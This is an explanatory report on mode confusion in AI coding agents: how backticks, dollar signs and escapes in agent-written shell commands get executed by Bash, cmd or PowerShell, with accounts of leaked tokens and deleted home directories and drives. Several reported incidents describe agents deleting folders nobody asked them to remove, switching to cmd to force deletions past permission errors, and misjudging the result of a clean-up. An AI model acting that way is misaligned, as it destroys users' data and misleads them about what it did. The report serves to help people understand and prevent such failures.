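# Mode confusion in language model agents between prose and execution

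## Mode errors, slips and mistakes, and how an agent's text is executed

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools as well as replying in text. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a file editor or a shell, which runs typed commands. The model produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, passes some of that text to the tools and returns the results. Each program along the way is a parser, which reads text by fixed rules and gives some characters a special meaning.

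Different parsers interpret the same punctuation differently. Backticks around a word format it as code in a chat window but run it as a command in a Unix shell. A backslash separates folders in a Windows path, but in the data format JSON it changes the meaning of the character after it. An agent that writes such a character by the wrong parser's rules can run an unintended command or delete files that were needed.

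Psychologists and interface designers described this kind of error decades before language models existed. They call it a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is performed in another.

### Modes and mode errors

Caps lock is a familiar example of a mode, because the same key gives "a" or "A" depending on whether the typist turned it on earlier. Larry Tesler, who designed early text editors at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, gave the usual definition in 1981 and repeats it in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*. He defines a mode as a state of the user interface that lasts for some time, is not tied to any particular object, and does nothing except "place an interpretation on operator input". Tesler also noted that a command language that uses plain letter keys for commands needs at least two modes, one for text and one for commands, and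 that typing text in command mode can have disastrous results. He added that the ways out of a mode tend to be inconsistent, so people get stuck.

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user in his definition of a mode. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), he calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture if it responds to that gesture differently depending on its current state, and that state is not the user's locus of attention, meaning what the user is attending to at that moment. Caps lock is therefore a mode for a typist who has forgotten it, but not for one who has just pressed it and has it in mind. A manual is enough to check Tesler's definition, which describes only the machine, while Raskin's also depends on the user's attention.

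Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, traces the name "mode error" to text editors too. One of his examples resembles an error an agent could make. A person tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while an experimental editor was in command mode. The editor interpreted the word as commands, which destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. In milder cases, people typed one editor's end-of-text symbol into other systems that had no use for it.

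Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) explain in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* that mode errors become possible when one action can have very different effects depending on the state of the system. They also counted these errors without asking subjects what they had intended. The subjects used a simulated version of the editor vi, where the letters h, j, k and l move the cursor in one mode and enter text in the other. The researchers counted a mode error when a stray run of those letters appeared in the inserted text, or when part of the text to be inserted appeared among the cursor commands.

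### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman treated mode errors as one kind of slip, which is an action the person did not intend. Norman's later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), says that in a slip the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. In a mistake, the other main kind of error, the action goes as intended, but the intention or the knowledge behind it is wrong.

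The 1981 classification rests on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from Norman's own collection. It sorts slips by the point at which something went wrong:

- Some arise while the intention is forming. Mode errors belong here, along with description errors, in which the person specifies the act too loosely and puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup.
- Others come from the wrong routine becoming active, or the right one fading. In a capture error a stronger habit takes over, as with the absent-minded man who goes upstairs to change for dinner and ends up in bed.
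- In the rest, an active routine fires at the wrong moment. A runner who was counting steps answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three".

Mode errors sit a little awkwardly in this scheme. The person presses exactly the keys they meant to press. Norman acknowledged as much: intention, specification and execution are all in order, and "the fault lies in specification of the situation". What makes the result a slip is that the person intended the effect those keys have in the other mode. (Whether a language model has intentions in a sense that would let it slip is a further question.)

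In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by asking first whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a failure in carrying out the action, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the error is probably a mistake, which is a fault in the plan.

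Reason then divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. Rule-based mistakes happen in situations that look familiar. The person may misapply a good rule, like a doctor who assumes a child's fever is flu during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. The person may also apply a bad rule, like the technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster and habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or the person may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard procedure. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where the person has no rule to apply and has to work out an answer on the spot.

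Each type of error occurs in medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease requires an adjustment makes a knowledge-based mistake.

Two of Reason's observations matter for agents. The first is that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are what he calls strong habit intrusions, in which a well-practised sequence runs in place of the intended one. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and killed six people. The second is that the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the error, because whether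 a commonplace slip ends in embarrassment or in deaths depends mostly on circumstances.

### One figure, two meanings: the Strasbourg accident

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon with 96 people on board and no visibility. The crew began the final descent at the correct distance, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of roughly 800. It hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

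The A320's autopilot accepted two kinds of descent command. In one mode the pilot set a vertical speed, and in the other a flight path angle, which is the slope of the descent in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and display window. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), one click of the knob meant a tenth of a degree in angle mode and 100 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. The briefed angle for the approach was 3.3 degrees. In vertical speed mode, the window showed a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "33".

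Little else in the cockpit helped the crew tell the two apart. The figures in the window were three times as large as the letters that showed the mode. The button that changed the mode was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude display to metres. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a short summary of the case, describes the mode control as a toggle-type switch, so the effect of pressing it also depended on the current mode.

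People often cite the crash as a plain case of mode confusion. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission was more careful. It could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty, and it kept three hypotheses:

1. The crew believed that angle mode was in force when it was not, because they forgot to change the mode or because they pressed the wrong button. The commission rated this "quite probable".
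2. The crew knew they were in vertical speed mode, had decided to stay in it, and dialled 33 because that was the figure from the briefing. The commission rated this "quite probable" as well.
3. The autopilot's control panel was faulty. The commission rated this "not very probable" in its analysis and "very improbable" in its conclusions.

The recordings did not show which explanation was correct. Fire destroyed the tape of the main flight data recorder, and the surviving second recorder had not recorded what the pilots selected on the panel. The commission could not show that the cockpit layout caused the accident, but it thought that the design could have contributed and that it made such errors more likely under a sudden workload. Incident reports from other flights suggested that pilots confused the two modes, and failed to notice for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours.

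Only the first hypothesis is a mode error in the strict sense. Forgetting to change the mode would be a lapse, and pressing the wrong button would be a slip. Either could have led to the mode error, in which the pilot entered a figure meant for a mode that was not in force. Under the second hypothesis, the crew had the mode right, but the captain carried over what the commission called "a dimensionless number" from the briefing and entered it without its unit. Both errors would have put "33" in the window and led to the same crash, so the outcome alone cannot show which occurred. Similarly, a misplaced backtick in an agent's command is not enough to identify the kind of error that produced it.

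### From token to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 12 of a software project on GitHub, saying that the project's `date` field is now in UTC. GitHub comments use Markdown, which formats text between backticks as code. Backticks around "date" are therefore good style, and they should reach GitHub unchanged.

The model outputs a single stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The stream contains both its messages to the user and its tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and fill in its arguments. Reserved markers or a fixed layout show where each tool call begins and ends.

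The harness is the first parser. It looks for those markers, sends the text outside them to the chat window and treats the text inside them as a tool call. In many systems the arguments take the form of JSON:

```
{"command": "gh issue comment 12 --body \"The `date` field is now in UTC\""}
```

JSON begins and ends every string with a double quote, so each double quote inside the command needs a backslash in front of it. This is escaping: marking a character so that a parser takes it literally. Backticks have no special meaning in JSON and need no mark. Decoding removes the two backslashes and leaves the command itself, in which `gh` is GitHub's command-line program:

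```
gh issue comment 12 --body "The `date` field is now in UTC"
```

The harness passes this line to a shell, in this case Bash, which is common on Linux. Before starting `gh`, Bash splits the line into words and expands some of them. The double quotes keep the comment together as one word, but they do not disable backticks. Bash runs the text between backticks as a command and replaces it with the output, which is called command substitution. `date` is also the name of a standard program that prints the current time.

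So `gh` starts with five arguments, and the last of them is:

```
The Sat Dec 5 14:02:11 UTC 2026 field is now in UTC
```

`gh` receives the text with no trace of the backticks, posts the comment and reports success. The harness passes that report back to the model. GitHub's Markdown parser, for which the agent wrote the backticks, has nothing to format. This is a silent failure, in which a command runs without an error message but leaves the wrong result. If the word between the backticks had not been the name of a program, Bash would have printed an error, put nothing in the gap and still let `gh` post the comment. Bash would also have run a command that deletes files if the backticks had contained one.

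Text crosses a boundary each time it passes from one parser to the next, and the number of boundaries varies. A file-editing tool usually writes the decoded text to disk without a shell, so the same sentence would have arrived there intact. On Windows, the older command shell, cmd, starts a program with one long string, and the program splits that string into arguments by its own quoting rules.

The table lists the main meanings of six characters. Its template column uses the syntax of Jinja, a language that many Python programs use to insert values into text.

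| Character | Markdown | Bash | Windows cmd | JSON | Template language (Jinja) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtick | Opens and closes code type; three in a row open a code block | Runs the enclosed text as a command, even inside double quotes | Usually ordinary | Ordinary inside a string | Ordinary in text |
| Dollar sign | Ordinary in the basic notation; encloses mathematics in many chat windows | Inserts a variable, or a command's output with `$( )`, even inside double quotes | Usually ordinary; variables use percent signs | Ordinary inside a string | Ordinary in text |
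| Backslash | Makes the next punctuation mark literal | Makes the next character literal outside quotes; does so for only a few characters inside double quotes | Separates folders in a path; the caret is the escape sign | Starts an escape such as `\"` or `\n` | Ordinary in text; starts an escape in a quoted string inside an expression |
| Double quote | Ordinary in running text | Keeps text together as one word, but leaves dollar signs and backticks active | Keeps text together and turns off operators such as `&`; a backslash does not escape it | Begins and ends every string | Ordinary in text; encloses a string inside an expression |
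| Tilde | Strikes text out in GitHub's version; three in a row open a code block | Means the home folder when it starts an unquoted word | Mostly ordinary; modifies some variables, as in `%~1` | Ordinary inside a string | Ordinary in text; joins strings inside an expression |
| Double brace | Ordinary | Ordinary, unless the braces enclose a comma or a range | Ordinary | Ordinary inside a string; an error outside one | Opens an expression and inserts its value |

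Each of the six is plain text in some places and an instruction in others. The table is also a simplification, because a single parser can have several states. In Bash, for example, a single quote makes every character literal until the next single quote, so putting the comment in single quotes would have sent the backticks to GitHub unchanged. Tesler complained about inconsistent ways out of a mode, and parsers have a very similar problem, because the symbol that makes a character literal in one parser may be ordinary text, or part of a file path, in the next.

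### Where the definition fits and where it is loose

A parser's rules meet the central part of Tesler's definition because, over the stretch of text they govern, they do nothing except interpret input. They also meet Raskin's condition that one gesture can have several responses, since a parser can treat the same backtick differently depending on where the model writes it.

Raskin's other condition is harder to apply because it is unclear what would count as a language model's locus of attention. (The "attention" in a model's architecture is a calculation that weights earlier tokens, and shares little more than the name with human attention.) But an observer can check whether the text of a command fits the mode in force. It fits if it has the quoting that its shell requires, whereas chat formatting belongs to some other mode. Sellen and colleagues counted mode errors from keystrokes in much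 the same way. This is enough to identify the error but, as at Strasbourg, may not be enough to explain it.

The comparison with mode errors in other systems is looser in how the modes are arranged. An autopilot or a text editor is in one mode at a time. An agent can change parser several times within a single message, from prose to tool call to quoted string and back, and the same text can also pass through several parsers in turn. The JSON decoder treated the backtick in the GitHub comment as plain text, Bash treated it as an operator, and the web page would have treated it as formatting if it had survived. Three modes applied to that one character, and the agent has to write text that comes out right after all of them.

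The agent also has no separate control for changing modes. The A320 had a button and vi has its escape key, both separate from the content that the person enters, whereas the quotation marks that change the rules in a shell command are part of the same text as the words they affect. The comparison can still hold, because context can change what the same input does without a mode switch. Sellen and colleagues argued that even the Macintosh, which people called "modeless", was full of modes. In its file manager, typing usually did little until the user selected an object, after which the same typing might rename it.

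Signs of a mode error also usually appear later for an agent than for a person. A person who types prose into vi's command mode sees the cursor jump after a letter or two and can stop. An agent normally finishes the whole command before the shell reads any of it, so the first sign of the wrong mode is what the command has already done.

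## Markdown backticks and dollar signs in shell commands

In the earlier example, double quotes kept the GitHub comment together as one word, but Bash still treated its backticks as command substitution. Double quotes also stop Bash from treating an asterisk as a pattern for file names. Bash allows some substitutions inside double quotes so that a script can put a variable or a command's output into a sentence.

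### What each kind of quoting leaves active

According to the *Double Quotes* page of GNU's Bash manual, every character inside double quotes is literal except the dollar sign, the backtick, the backslash and sometimes the exclamation mark. The exclamation mark recalls earlier commands, but Bash normally turns this feature on only in interactive sessions, so many agents never encounter it. A backslash is special only before a dollar sign, a backtick, a double quote, another backslash or a line break. An agent can therefore keep a Markdown backtick by putting a backslash before it, and Bash will remove the backslash.

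Without that backslash, Bash carries out command substitution. According to GNU's *Command Substitution*, the command runs in a subshell, a copy of the current shell with the same variables, and Bash removes any line breaks at the end of the output. Within double quotes, Bash does not split the output into words. The subshell cannot change the variables of the shell that started it, but any files it deletes stay deleted. The backtick form is the one that conflicts with Markdown. The manual marks it as deprecated and gives `$(command)` as the standard form, but Bash still accepts both.

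Bash replaces a dollar sign followed by a name with the value of that variable. It replaces a dollar sign followed by a digit with one of the arguments passed to the script, and in an agent's command these are usually unset. "The upgrade costs $50" in double quotes becomes "The upgrade costs 0", because Bash reads $5 as the unset fifth argument and keeps the 0. Two dollar signs in a row, which introduce a displayed formula in many chat windows, become the shell's process ID. Bash prints no error for an unset variable unless a setting that forbids them is turned on.

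Single quotes switch all of this off, including the backslash. That leaves no way to write an apostrophe inside them, and English prose is full of apostrophes:

```
git commit -m 'Don't call `parse_date` if it isn't needed'
```

The apostrophe in "Don't" ends the quoted text and the one in "isn't" starts it again. The backticks between them are therefore unquoted, so Bash tries to run `parse_date` before it starts Git. Git then fails because it treats unquoted words such as "call" as file names. The usual workaround is to close the quotes, add an escaped apostrophe and reopen the quotes, as in `'Don'\''t'`.

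For longer text, agents often use a heredoc, a block of lines that follows the command and ends at a marker of the writer's choice. This one writes a file:

```
cat > notes.md <<EOF
Call `parse_date` first. The plan costs $50.
EOF
```

The file will contain "Call  first. The plan costs 0." According to the GNU manual, Bash expands variables and commands in a here-document if the opening marker is unquoted, and leaves the text unchanged if any part of the marker is quoted. Writing `<<'EOF'` would have kept the sentence intact. The quotation marks can be hundreds of lines above the backtick they affect, and the closing marker looks the same either way.

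| Form | Splits at spaces | Inserts variables | Runs backticks and `$( )` | Main hazard in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost any punctuation |
| Double quotes | No | Yes | Yes | Backticks, dollar signs, inner double quotes |
| Single quotes | No | No | No | Apostrophes |
| Heredoc, plain marker | No | Yes | Yes | Backticks, dollar signs |
| Heredoc, quoted marker | No | No | No | A line identical to the marker, after which Bash runs the rest as commands |

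### A commit message, character by character

Git, the program most software projects use to track changes, stores a short message with each change. Programmers like to format code in these messages as they would in a chat. Eren (2023), in *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages*, describes using backticks to set a function's name in monospace. Suppose an agent does the same:

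```
git commit -m "Fix crash in `parse_date` when input is empty"
```

Bash processes the line from left to right:

1. It reads `git`, `commit` and `-m` as three separate words.
2. The first double quote begins a fourth word. Spaces no longer separate anything, and Bash copies "Fix crash in" and the space after it.
3. The first backtick begins a command. Bash collects characters until the second backtick, which gives it `parse_date`, and starts a subshell to run that.
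4. The subshell finds no program called `parse_date`. It prints "command not found" on the error channel and nothing on the output channel.
5. Bash inserts this empty output, copies the rest of the sentence with its leading space, and ends the word at the closing quote.
6. Only now does Bash start Git, which receives a finished message and has no way to tell that a word is missing.

Git stores this:

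```
Fix crash in  when input is empty
```

The only trace in the message is a double space. Maxson Engineering Notes' *zSH Backtick Execution* records the same fault with a file name, `build.yml`, in zsh, the default shell on Macs. Function names are often written with parentheses, as in `parse_date()`. Bash parses this as the start of a function definition and reports a syntax error instead, but the name is still missing from the message.

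The damage depends on which word the writer put in backticks. If the word is `test`, the shell runs a built-in command that prints nothing when called without arguments, so the word disappears from the commit message without an error. If it is `ls`, the shell inserts a list of files into the sentence. If it is `make`, the shell would build the project and insert the build log.

PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, damages the text differently because it treats the backtick as an escape character. For example, "test" in backticks becomes a tab followed by "est". *Terminal Backtick Hazard*, an instruction file for agents dated April 2026, warns about commit messages and issue texts in both shells. Its description slightly overstates the problem by saying that backticks break in all shells, since cmd usually treats them as ordinary characters.

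People made this error long before agents did. In a January 2022 discussion that Lightrun reproduces, someone reported it as a security problem in husky, a tool that runs checks on Git commits. One commenter replied that command substitution is a feature and recommended single quotes. Another found by testing that the command ran while the shell was building the message, not when someone later displayed it, so a damaged commit message is harmless to read.

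### Why the damage often goes unseen

Every program returns an exit code when it ends, and zero means success. For the commit, Bash reports Git's exit code, which is zero because Git stored the message it received. The failure inside the backticks does not change that code, and even the common Bash setting that stops a script at the first failed command ignores a failure there. In *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of Bash commands written by language models, between 23.4 and 47.0 per cent of the failed runs still returned zero.

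The shell sometimes prints an error, but not for an empty variable. For `parse_date`, it prints one line, "command not found", alongside Git's normal report of a successful commit. An agent can easily mistake that line for noise, and many commands discard their error messages, so the line never appears.

The session log doesn't help much either, because it shows the command as the agent wrote it, with the function name in place, and not the text that Bash passed on. Anyone who checks the log will see a correct sentence. On GitHub's website, the double space usually disappears too, because browsers display a run of ordinary spaces as one. To find the fault, someone has to fetch the stored text and compare it with the intended text, and there is little reason to do that after a report of success.

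### Access tokens in a public GitHub issue

On 5 March 2026, the security firm GoPlus reported that an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had published its own access tokens while creating a GitHub issue. The agent had put the text of the issue, which contained the word "set" in backticks, into a Bash command. Coinlive relays the report from the news service BlockBeats.

In Bash, the built-in command `set`, run without arguments, lists every shell variable. The list includes environment variables, which each program inherits from the one that started it. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables to avoid writing them into files. The subshell inherited all the variables and printed them, and Bash inserted the list into the issue. According to Coinlive, this made more than 100 lines of sensitive information public, including Telegram keys and authentication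 tokens.

This was the same fault as in the commit message, but here the output of `set` included tokens. The command succeeds, so there would have been no error message. If the body was in double quotes, as is usual, Bash would have passed the whole list as a single argument with its line breaks intact. A filter that looks for dangerous commands would have had little to detect, because `set` is a harmless command and an ordinary English word. The harm came from posting its output on a public page. Correcting the issue afterwards does not undo the leak, since GitHub keeps earlier versions of edited text and emails new issues to people who follow the project. The owner has to replace every exposed token.

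GoPlus advised developers to call GitHub's API directly instead of assembling shell commands, to keep secrets out of the environment of tasks that do not need them, and to have a person review critical operations. The account of the incident comes from GoPlus, and Coinlive's coverage includes no statement from OpenClaw's developers. The mechanism is easy to reproduce because Bash behaves this way by design.

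### A deleted home directory

The second incident involved Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Vaughan's *Data as Code* reports that on 4 August 2026 a Windows user asked Codex to inspect the saved records of earlier sessions, which Codex stores as JSONL files, with a separate piece of JSON on each line. Codex wrote a Bash command that put the path of one of these files where Bash expects a program. The version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows then began to execute the file as a script.

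The first line of the file held the instructions that OpenAI gives the model at the start of a session. They included examples of commands that the model must never run, formatted in Markdown with backticks. Bash ran one of them, `rm -rf $HOME`, which deletes the user's home directory.

Bash treats the double quotes around a JSON string as ordinary shell quotes, so the backticks and dollar signs inside stayed active. A line of JSON is not a valid command, but Bash carries out substitutions before it looks for the program to run, so the missing-command error comes too late to prevent them. The agent's command also discarded error messages and ignored the exit code, so nobody would have seen the error.

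Vaughan compares the incident to the "confused deputy", a problem Norman Hardy described in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and a user got it to overwrite that file by naming it as the output file. In this incident, Bash had the permission and the agent supplied the wrong path. But no outsider was trying to misdirect anything, and Vaughan is clear that this was not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read.

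This case also differs from the commit message because the backticks were appropriate where they were written, in instructions for a language model. The agent's error was to treat a data file as a program, which changed the meaning of every backtick in it. The agent could not have quoted the examples carefully in its own command, because the command named only the file. Vaughan points out that Codex's detection of dangerous commands, which examined only that command, could not help for the same reason. Vaughan suggests that developers describe forbidden commands in plain language or encode the backticks before saving the instructions to disk.

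This account also rests on a user's report, issue 36937 in the public Codex tracker. The issue was still open when Vaughan wrote, and Vaughan cites no confirmation of the cause from OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed a different kind of deletion. Willison (2026) quotes a 16 July statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about "a handful of reports" in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox, the barrier that limits which files a command can reach. The model tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

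That case involves a dollar sign but no backtick. Bash replaces `$HOME` with whatever folder the variable holds at the time of expansion. Sottiaux called the deletion "an honest mistake" and did not describe the commands. One possible cause is a harness that starts a new shell for each command. A change to `HOME` in one command would be lost before the next, so a clean-up that was safe in the first shell would delete the user's files in the second.

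### Complaints in public trackers

Most reports are about wasted time and spoiled text. Issue 29619 in the tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is titled "Avoid shell quoting issues when passing markdown to cli tools like gh". Another Claude Code issue describes repeated failures with heredocs and quoting when the agent writes files to remote servers, with several attempts each time. Users of Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, reported that it failed to create files with heredocs. These are users' complaints, and the vendors may not agree with the diagnoses.

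Li and colleagues screened 412 candidate reports of this kind and read 34 in full to decide what their test should cover. Seven were outside the scope of the study. In 17 of the other 27, the model had written a faulty Bash command, and in the remaining ten the fault lay in the harness. They added 86 incidents from their own work with coding agents, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude. They chose all of these cases to cover the kinds of failure that occur, so the counts don't measure how often an agent gets a command wrong.

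One of the resulting tasks combines most of this section's hazards in two lines of text. The model has to write a file that contains a backslash, the word "date" in backticks, single and double quotes, and `$(pwd)`, which Bash replaces with the name of the current folder. The obvious solution, `echo` with the text in double quotes, fails in three places because Bash runs both `date` and `pwd`, and the double quote inside the text ends the string early. Single quotes work if the model closes and reopens them around each single quote in the text.

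The strongest models now get 91 to 100 per cent of these tasks right when Bash is the only parser involved. Each remaining failure still wastes a model response and a tool call before any repair begins. Agents often recover by writing the command to a temporary script and running that, which avoids a layer of quoting but can leave stray files behind. In five of the 17 reports, the text also had to pass through a second shell, for example on a remote server, so correct quoting for the first shell was not enough.

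## Escaped quotation marks and deleted Windows drives

When a command passes through two shells, each removes a layer of quotation marks and escapes. The writer has to add those layers in reverse order, starting with the one for the last parser. A command that works in one shell therefore needs new escapes if another parser runs first, and a third parser requires escaping those escapes too.

### How the backslashes multiply

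Suppose text passes through parsers that all read double-quoted strings and use the backslash as the escape character, as in JSON and C. For one parser, the writer puts a backslash before every backslash and double quote in the text. For two, the writer repeats this on the result, which also escapes the backslashes added in the first round.

Let b(n) be the number of backslashes it takes to deliver one literal backslash through n parsers. Each extra parser doubles it. Let q(n) be the number of backslashes needed before a literal double quote. Each extra parser doubles those and adds one for the quotation mark itself:

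```
b(0) = 1    b(n+1) = 2 b(n)        so  b(n) = 2^n
q(0) = 0    q(n+1) = 2 q(n) + 1    so  q(n) = 2^n - 1
```

For the second line, adding 1 to both sides gives q(n+1) + 1 = 2(q(n) + 1). The quantity q(n) + 1 starts at 1 and doubles with each parser, so it equals 2^n.

| Parsers | Literal backslash | Literal double quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\\` (2) | `\"` (1 before the quote) |
| 2 | `\\\\` (4) | `\\\"` (3 before the quote) |
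| 3 | `\\\\\\\\` (8) | `\\\\\\\"` (7 before the quote) |

An agent reaches three quite easily. Here it sends the command `echo "hi"`, with its quotation marks, first to a nested Bash, then to a nested Bash on a remote server, and finally to the same server with the whole line inside a JSON tool call:

```
bash -c "echo \"hi\""
ssh host "bash -c \"echo \\\"hi\\\"\""
{"command": "ssh host \"bash -c \\\"echo \\\\\\\"hi\\\\\\\"\\\"\""}
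```

Programmers' own tools use the same recurrence. The sample code in Microsoft's *everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* builds a command line for another program. When it reaches a double quote preceded by *n* backslashes, it writes 2*n* + 1 backslashes before the quote.

The formula gives a safe number of backslashes, but fewer sometimes work because Bash leaves a backslash alone before most letters. Writing even seven backslashes is tedious but not difficult, because the rule is mechanical. Still, Li and colleagues found that adding a single parser measurably affects models' success. The rule fails if one of the parsers does not treat the backslash as an escape character.

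### What a backslash means on Windows

Windows separates folders with backslashes, so treating every backslash as an escape would make every path awkward to write. Many Windows programs instead treat backslashes in a path as ordinary characters, but a backslash before a quotation mark escapes it (Microsoft, 2010). Microsoft's *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments* gives this rule for programs that use Microsoft's C startup code.

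In the two Windows shells the backslash is not an escape sign at all, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* confirms for PowerShell.

| Parser | Effect of `\"` inside a double-quoted string |
|---|---|
| JSON, C, Bash | A literal quotation mark |
| Programs that use Microsoft's C rules | A literal quotation mark |
| PowerShell | A backslash, then the end of the string |
| cmd | A backslash, then a quotation mark that turns quoting on or off |

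An agent that has learned `\"` from JSON, C and Bash will therefore be right in most places and wrong in both Windows shells.

### How one folder became a whole drive

On 15 June 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The move worked. The agent then decided to delete the empty folder left behind. The user recovered the command from Cursor's database and posted it in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. With the user's name left out, it begins:

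```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\"" 2>&1;
```

`rmdir`, also called `rd`, deletes a folder. With `/s` it also deletes everything inside, and with `/q` it does not ask first. `cmd /c` starts cmd, the older Windows shell, to run one command. A semicolon separates this command from the Python check that follows. The first shell was probably PowerShell, because cmd does not use semicolons to separate commands.

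In Windows PowerShell, the version that comes with Windows, the command goes wrong like this:

1. The first double quote opens a string. The backslash after `/q` is an ordinary character, so the next double quote, which should have introduced the path, closes the string. It now contains `rmdir /s /q \`.
2. The path comes directly after that closing quote, and PowerShell treats it as a new argument. (Microsoft documents this for text after a closing parenthesis and does not mention quoted strings, but PowerShell does the same with both.) The two double quotes at the end of the path form an empty string and disappear.
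3. PowerShell joins the arguments into one string with a space between them. It also puts quotation marks around the argument that contains spaces, so cmd receives `"rmdir /s /q \" c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\`.
4. cmd has to decide whether to keep those quotation marks. Microsoft's *cmd* lists five conditions for keeping them, one of which is that the text inside names an executable file. `rmdir /s /q \` does not, so cmd strips the pair.

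What finally runs is:

```
rmdir /s /q \ c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\
```

`rmdir` accepts several targets and deletes them in order. The first target is now a lone backslash, and Microsoft explains that a path beginning with a backslash starts at the root directory, whatever the current folder is. The agent had therefore asked to delete the whole current drive, and then the one folder it meant to delete.

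The output supports this. It ran to about 95 kilobytes, mostly "access denied" messages for protected files, which deleting one empty folder would not have produced. The paths in the posted lines also begin with a bare backslash, as in `\PROGRA~1\`. If the target had been `C:\`, they should begin with the drive letter.

About 200 GB disappeared and the user had to reinstall Windows. The agent had described the command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", which matters for deciding whether this was a slip or a mistake. In its next reasoning step, the agent noted that a quoting problem had deleted the root of C: and that the move had succeeded.

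The agent had counted its backslashes correctly. Cursor's JSON record shows three before each inner quotation mark, the number the formula gives for two parsers. The same quoting would have protected the path in a Bash command. In PowerShell, the agent could have put a backtick before each inner quotation mark or used PowerShell's own `Remove-Item` instead of cmd.

### Which explanation fits the documentation

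People who lost data this way have blamed different parts of the command. The user in the June case thought that cmd damaged the path when it stripped the outer quotation marks, but the space that separates the backslash from the path comes from PowerShell. If cmd had received the command exactly as written, without PowerShell in front, stripping the outer pair would have left `\"c:\Users\...`, a malformed path with the backslash still attached rather than a lone backslash.

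A second logged case involved almost the same command. On 28 July 2026, a Cursor subagent, which carries out part of a task for the main agent, tried to delete a temporary folder called `_tmp_xlsx_inspect` on a D: drive. Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in about 40 seconds. The user's post, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, gives two causes: a backslash at the end of the path escaped the closing quotation mark, and the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting.

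Neither explanation accounts for the lost drive. The backslash before the last quotation mark was the agent's escape character, so the folder's path did not itself end in a backslash. The idea that this backslash escaped the quotation mark also relies on the C rule, which PowerShell does not follow. Nor does `rmdir`, because it is part of cmd.

The shell's location does explain why the command returned code 32, which Windows uses for a file in use, and why the temporary folder survived. Microsoft notes that `rd` cannot delete the current directory and reports it as in use. The agent concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages listed `\Program Files` and `\System Volume Information`.

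The post suggests that it is safer to move to a parent folder first and leave off any trailing backslash. But someone who did both and kept `\"` in a command passed from PowerShell to cmd would still delete the drive.

In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user reported that the agent tried to delete a test folder called `qa,comma`. The user then found the whole workspace nearly empty. The user correctly described how the command passed from PowerShell to cmd, but suspected that the path had been lost and that `rmdir` had fallen back on the current folder. According to Microsoft's documentation, the command requires a path, so a missing one should produce an error. By the steps above, the target was the root of the E: drive. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, which may have stopped it before it deleted much outside the workspace,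 or a sandbox may have protected the rest. The post includes no output that would show which happened.

Press accounts of an earlier Codex case match the documentation most closely. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, explains that the script used a backslash where PowerShell needs a backtick, and that the command line interpreted the stray backslash as the root of the drive. Gizmochina gives the same cause. According to Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo*, the script repeated the deletion on every pass of its loop.

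### The reported cases

The same kind of command appears in reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Cursor's Composer 2.0 and two versions of xAI's Grok, so a flaw in one model is an unlikely explanation.

In several cases the agent turned to cmd after something else had failed. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the user had typed only "sync" on a company's Windows server, and the agent tried to delete a folder to get past a permission problem. In *Agent wiped D*, Windows would not let the agent delete a running program's files, so the agent tried again with `rmdir`. The agent in *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data* first tried PowerShell's `Remove-Item` and, by the user's account, switched to cmd if that failed.

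Another Cursor report, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, gives the intended folder but not the full command. The table includes it because Cursor's staff recognised the pattern.

| Case | Intended target | Command | Reported loss | Vendor's answer |
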